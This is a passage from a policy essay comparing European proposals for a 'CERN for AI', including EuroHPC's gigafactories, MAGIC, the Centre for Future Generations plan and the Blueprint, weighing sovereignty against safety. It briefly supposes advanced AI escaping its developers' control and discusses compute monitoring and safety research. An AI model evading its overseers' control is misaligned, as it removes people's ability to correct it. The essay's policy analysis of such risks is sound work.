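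The Commission's comparison with CERN is strongest on sharing equipment, since no university and very few European companies could pay €4 billion for a computer. In its proposal for the regulation, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argued that public investment alongside industry would open the gigafactories to researchers, public bodies, start-ups and established companies in every member state. That access would benefit the public, even if the institution providing it does not resemble CERN.

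Using a regulation instead of a treaty has probably also saved the Commission time, though not as much as it might have hoped. The regulation was in force eleven months after von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in Paris. However, the winners will probably sign their contracts in 2027 and then have up to 18 months to open, so some sites may not start work until late 2028 or later. CERN's founding treaty came into force little more than a year after the states signed it, though they had negotiated for some time beforehand.

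CAIRNE's own view of CERN has changed considerably since 2018. As CLAIRE, it sought industry money, called its plan a *distributed* CERN for AI and left the legal form open. Hoos and Irgens now praise CERN for its treaty, its purely public funding and its single site. By their criteria, the 2018 plan would have done well on visiting researchers and fairly well on long-term funding, but failed on purely public funding.

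CLAIRE's disappointment with the EU's many smaller AI projects probably helps explain the change. But the success of one laboratory doesn't show that all six attributes are necessary, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory manages with six sites. The case for independence from industry is the strongest of the six, because independence affects who decides what the machines are used for.

### American customers and American chips

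Hoos and Irgens want a CERN for AI mainly to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, its ability to develop and run key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. The gigafactories have the same aim. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, supported them for that reason in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (March 2026), but asked EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty when it chose the winners.

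EuroHPC requires an entity under European control to lead each consortium. The site must be in the EU, and qualified staff must run its critical services from there. The operating data must also stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign courts and security agencies.

These conditions do not fully apply to hyperscalers, the few mostly American companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale. A gigafactory may sell them capacity in bulk. A hyperscaler could then manage its part of the site itself and sell services from it to its own customers, and those services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". The consortium must still screen the final users, and the public oversight body must approve access that raises security concerns.

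Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the companies most able to fill a gigafactory are likely to be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Citing the Commission's impact assessment for another law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, it says that European data centre owners already favour long leases to Amazon, Microsoft or Google because they bring a quicker return.

EuroHPC lets a site start with a few large customers to cover its costs, but says this dependence should be temporary. Each bidder must present a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" to bring in more of the European AI sector. Bidders propose their own timetables, which EuroHPC considers when it scores the bids.

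Whether this is enough depends on how quickly European demand grows. If it grows slowly, a consortium will have a strong financial reason to keep its American customers, and the public buyers will have little reason to let the site fail. Banning hyperscalers would avoid the problem but might leave some sites without a bidder, given Deutsche Telekom's doubts about filling one. EuroHPC could have capped the share of any single foreign customer and lowered the cap over time, which would have been easier to enforce than a strategy.

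Open Future also questions whether Europe will need computing centres of this kind. Building them ahead of demand encourages European companies and researchers to develop the sort of AI that uses them. Any large scientific instrument, including CERN's, has a similar effect on research, but particle physicists had agreed that they needed an accelerator.

The gigafactories will also depend on chips from the United States, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* on the day the tender opened. EuroHPC expects each site to run on European-controlled software within four years of opening, but only encourages bidders to consider European processors by the second phase, if they are good enough. This is realistic, since a site with slow chips would struggle to attract customers. But it means that much of the money will go to American suppliers, and that the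 US government could delay a gigafactory's expansion by restricting exports, even if the chips already installed kept running.

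## Is the European case about sovereignty or about safety?

A government can want a CERN for AI for two different reasons. It may want European capability, meaning models, companies and researchers that do not depend on American or Chinese suppliers. Or it may want very capable AI to be controllable, either by learning how to make it safe or by putting the riskiest work under joint control. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) assigns these aims to separate bodies: a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access to the best systems, and an "AI Safety Project" for safety research.

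Sovereignty and safety can conflict. If a European laboratory discovered how to make AI reliable but Google was the first to use the discovery, the laboratory would have succeeded at safety and failed at sovereignty. It could also build a model as good as OpenAI's but just as poorly understood, which would achieve sovereignty without safety.

### The reasons Europeans have given

CLAIRE's founders based their case mainly on competition. In their 2018 vision document, Hoos and colleagues began with American investment and China's plan for supremacy in AI by 2030, and warned that Europe was losing its researchers. They put less emphasis on safety, but wanted research on fairness, transparency and value alignment, which means making AI systems act on the values people want them to have.

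CLAIRE's founders also made a bolder proposal, an "AI manifesto" modelled on the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that nuclear war could end the human race. AI researchers would set limits on the responsible use of specialised systems, consider the consequences of creating "general, human-level AI", and define how to measure whether a system stayed within the limits. The founders wanted something closer to a technical standard than the 1955 manifesto, which only appealed to governments, but they did not give the Hub the job of testing systems against that standard.

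By November 2023, sovereignty had become the main argument. CLAIRE and euRobotics justified their €100 billion moonshot by warning of lasting dependence on foreign technology, and called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". They also worried about "badly made or malevolent AI", and thought it too important to leave to companies. But they judged safety by the EU's seven criteria for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. These criteria suit a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but give much less guidance on a system that might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developers' control.

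In her Paris speech of February 2025, von der Leyen treated safety as a matter that earlier summits had dealt with, saying they had laid "the groundwork for AI safety", "but this Summit is focused on action". She noted that some people expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year. She then announced computing centres to train very large models, but gave them no safety task. Safety was the purpose of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and in the same passage she promised to cut red tape.

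Since then, the argument from dependence has become much more concrete. According to Caudron's *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the US government cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models on 12 June 2026. By the end of that month, Euronews had published an opinion article titled *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026). In December, 59 founders and scientists warned Brussels that Europe was losing the global race, according to Kostanic's *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (2026). European countries have also agreed to create a public-private European Future AI Lab, with more than €1 billion in initial funding, to work on frontier models. Its stated purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

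*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a recent plan, gives more attention to safety, combining economic strength with protecting citizens from "AI-enabled shocks". Its backers include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager. But the target that made the news, 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, was about competitiveness (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year…*).

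### Proposals that begin with safety

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind. He argued that some problems were too complex for a single laboratory and not profitable enough for Google or Facebook. In 2023, he applied the same argument to safety in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*. He wrote that nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts, resist attempts to misuse it or foresee the harm its advice might do, and that the companies' combined efforts had not achieved much. He wanted the new institution to work on present dangers, such as criminals and terrorists using chatbots, and on the loss of control over future machines.

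*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further, proposing that MAGIC be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. States that signed its treaty would ban all other training runs above a computing limit, and cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' runs, would have to block them. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, less than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, which was already on sale.

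MAGIC's researchers would start with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable ones, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in a facility cut off from the internet and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and they could go to prison for leaking secrets. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries.

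Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for this exclusivity, because CERN alone controls the Large Hadron Collider. The comparison is weak because no law stops another country from building a collider, and CERN's treaty requires it to publish its results. A closer precedent is the Manhattan Project, which they also cite, as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret.

*Taking control* (2023) also acknowledges that safer designs may be less capable, that a single laboratory may have fewer ideas than many, and that better algorithms could eventually make a limit on computation useless. It deliberately leaves aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban. Yet the whole plan depends on their agreement because, as the paper explains, the ban would let MAGIC study dangerous systems without having to race anyone.

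### Two attempts to have both

The Centre for Future Generations, which later criticised RAISE, has tried hardest to combine sovereignty and safety. Its first report, *CERN for AI* (September 2024), said a public institute would bring Europe economic growth, better security and trustworthy AI. It called trustworthy AI perhaps the most important of these, because making frontier AI safe and reliable "remains an unsolved scientific problem". The report argued that companies were mostly copying one another's methods, so the institute should try approaches they neglected. It could run three to ten research programmes at once, for example on AI with mathematically proven limits or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

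The think tank also explained why the AI Act would not be enough. Work on the law began in 2020, but some requirements for high-risk systems would apply only from 2027. A developer could also avoid the European market, and criminals could still use its product to attack Europeans.

CLAIRE had wanted no permanent researchers at its Hub, but the Centre for Future Generations wanted 3,000 staff, slightly more than CERN had in 2017, at an average cost of €500,000 a year each. They would work at one talent hub in an attractive city. The one to five computing hubs could be anywhere with land and reliable electricity. The project would cost an estimated €31.5 billion over three years, with €24.5 billion going to chips, networks and buildings, €4.5 billion to staff, and the rest to energy and other running costs.

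Most of the research would be open. Work on models with dangerous abilities would take place under much tighter security, designed to keep out criminal gangs and most state hackers. A special unit would assess the risks of new models, including those from other developers, and warn governments.

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, turned this into an institutional plan. They proposed a joint undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC, whose first members would be the EU and EEA countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. At least 25% of spending on computing and staff would go to "foundational" research on reliability, interpretability and verifiable designs. Applied to the whole budget, that would be:

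- Over three years: 25% × €31.5 billion = about €7.9 billion
- Per year: €7.9 billion ÷ 3 = about €2.6 billion, more than twice CERN's budget in 2018

The 25% minimum that Petropoulos and colleagues proposed for safety would fund a very large programme, but up to three-quarters of the money could go to larger models, applications and hardware. They also required the institution to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one", whereas work on the most advanced systems could come later. They set the minimum because they expected, probably rightly, that money would otherwise go to work with quick results.

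*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond Europe and addresses "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that are too small to keep up with the United States and China alone. At the time, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. The paper's 29 authors include Holger Hoos and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known voices on AI risk.

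They argued that such countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If these countries use foreign AI, the supplier can read their data, raise the price or cut them off. If they avoid it, they fall behind economically and militarily. The way out is to share the fixed costs, which are rising fast. The Blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to more than $20 billion.

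Abecassis and colleagues thought a partnership could attract the necessary researchers, since 87 of the 100 most cited came from or worked in countries outside the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who left for California long ago, but it explains the role of safety in the plan. A commitment to responsible AI would be "a strategic goal and talent attractor" that could persuade some of these emigrants to return. The partnership would also strengthen its members' militaries, which CERN's treaty would forbid.

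The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Members | Openness | Exclusive rights | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE and euRobotics | EU and associated countries, perhaps also Canada, Japan and the US | Shared facilities and data | None | European alternatives to foreign generative AI by 2030 |
| Marcus | International | Left open | None | Solutions to safety problems that companies neglect |
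| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Very secret | All work above a computing limit | Advanced AI that is proven safe |
| Centre for Future Generations | Europe and trusted partners | Open, except for risky work | None | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and economic growth |
| Blueprint | Bridge powers | Members decide | None | Frontier models that members control |

Several of the Blueprint's authors work for organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. Yet its central thesis cites sovereignty, democratic values, competitiveness, innovation and national security, and the Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented the plan to the public in similar terms. The Centre for Future Generations also adapted its message to its audience, telling the Commission in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that trustworthy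 models could win the EU a "multi-trillion euro market share".

Arguments about sovereignty are more likely to persuade a finance ministry. A country that pays for its own AI industry keeps much of the benefit, whereas safety research helps everyone, including countries that paid nothing. But particle physics research also helps countries that don't pay for it, and governments have funded CERN for seventy years.

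### Would a European developer make AI safer?

A public laboratory could do the safety research that companies put off. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control future systems. OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had publicly promised, and later disbanded it. A European institute with a protected safety budget might do better. It could also be more open about its models and so put commercial pressure on other developers to do the same, which the think tank calls a "race to the top".

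A drafter of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for binding international limits, argues in *A CERN for AI is a distraction* that the only politically realistic version is a new laboratory that tries to catch up, and that it would do little for safety. The drafter thinks that merging the leading companies and pausing development would help, but that this won't happen. In the drafter's view, enforcement and political will are missing, not more research, so governments should first agree on red lines and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The drafter also urges people who promote a CERN for AI because they fear a catastrophe to "say it, and don't play 4D chess".

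A laboratory that stays years behind adds little pressure to the race, but it may miss dangers that appear only in the newest systems. If it catches up, it can study those dangers, but it also becomes another competitor. The problem is smaller for some kinds of research. A method for understanding or limiting a model could be valuable long before it worked on the largest models, and even MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones.

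I would separate research from enforcement less sharply than the drafter does, because a red line is only useful if inspectors can tell when a model has crossed it.

Developing such tests takes access to powerful models and to people who understand them, as CLAIRE's founders seem to have recognised in 2018. Any safer design needs enforcement just as much as the tests do. If a design costs more or performs worse, competing companies will ignore it unless a law makes them use it.

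Much also depends on whether the developer would ever stop. MAGIC would have to stop if it could not prove its models safe. In the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, two independent expert boards would review the institution's work in public, but the member countries would have the final say. The Blueprint names no finding that would make its partners stop, and governments that had spent billions to keep up would be reluctant to. As written, both European plans would probably add a more careful competitor to the race without slowing it.

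Supporters of sovereignty can reasonably reply that the race is already under way and Europe has almost no influence over it. Abecassis and colleagues expect countries with their own frontier models to have more weight in negotiations on global rules, including, presumably, the red lines. Caudron would rather see Europe leave the race and concentrate on useful applications. He argues that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order. But the American cut-off he describes required only control over who could use a model, not a superweapon.

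### Can rented computers serve a safety mission?

The gigafactories will sell computing time, so a European safety programme would probably have to rent it. The Centre for Future Generations and Abecassis and colleagues both warn against relying on rented foreign computers. The owner could steal algorithms, tamper with a model or end the contract in a political crisis. The Blueprint accepts renting only as a way to begin.

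These objections are weaker for a gigafactory, which will be in the EU and under European leadership. But a safety team that needs most of a site for a long training run can count only on the operator's best efforts to provide it. Dangerous models also need strict security, which is harder to guarantee in a building shared with commercial customers, possibly including hyperscalers.

Much safety research does not require a whole computing site. Researchers who test models or study their inner workings need regular access to good chips, but it matters little to them who owns the building. Renting chips also spares a public institute from owning hardware that soon becomes outdated.

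A facility that rents out computing power can even improve safety. Hausenloy and colleagues would use cloud companies to enforce their ban because these companies can see how large a training run is. They also suggest a "compute bank", which would give outside researchers remote access to computing power and monitor how they used it. Gigafactories could do something similar if their contracts required operators to report very large runs and refuse those that had not passed a safety review.

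Renting computing power cannot supply a research programme. Petropoulos and colleagues criticised the smaller AI factories for having no targeted research strategy and no governance suited to increasingly autonomous AI. More chips will not fix either problem. The Commission could start with the €600 million it has set aside to buy researchers time at the gigafactories. If it reserved a quarter of that for work on reliability and control, as the think tank suggested for its proposed institution, safety researchers would have €150 million of computing time.
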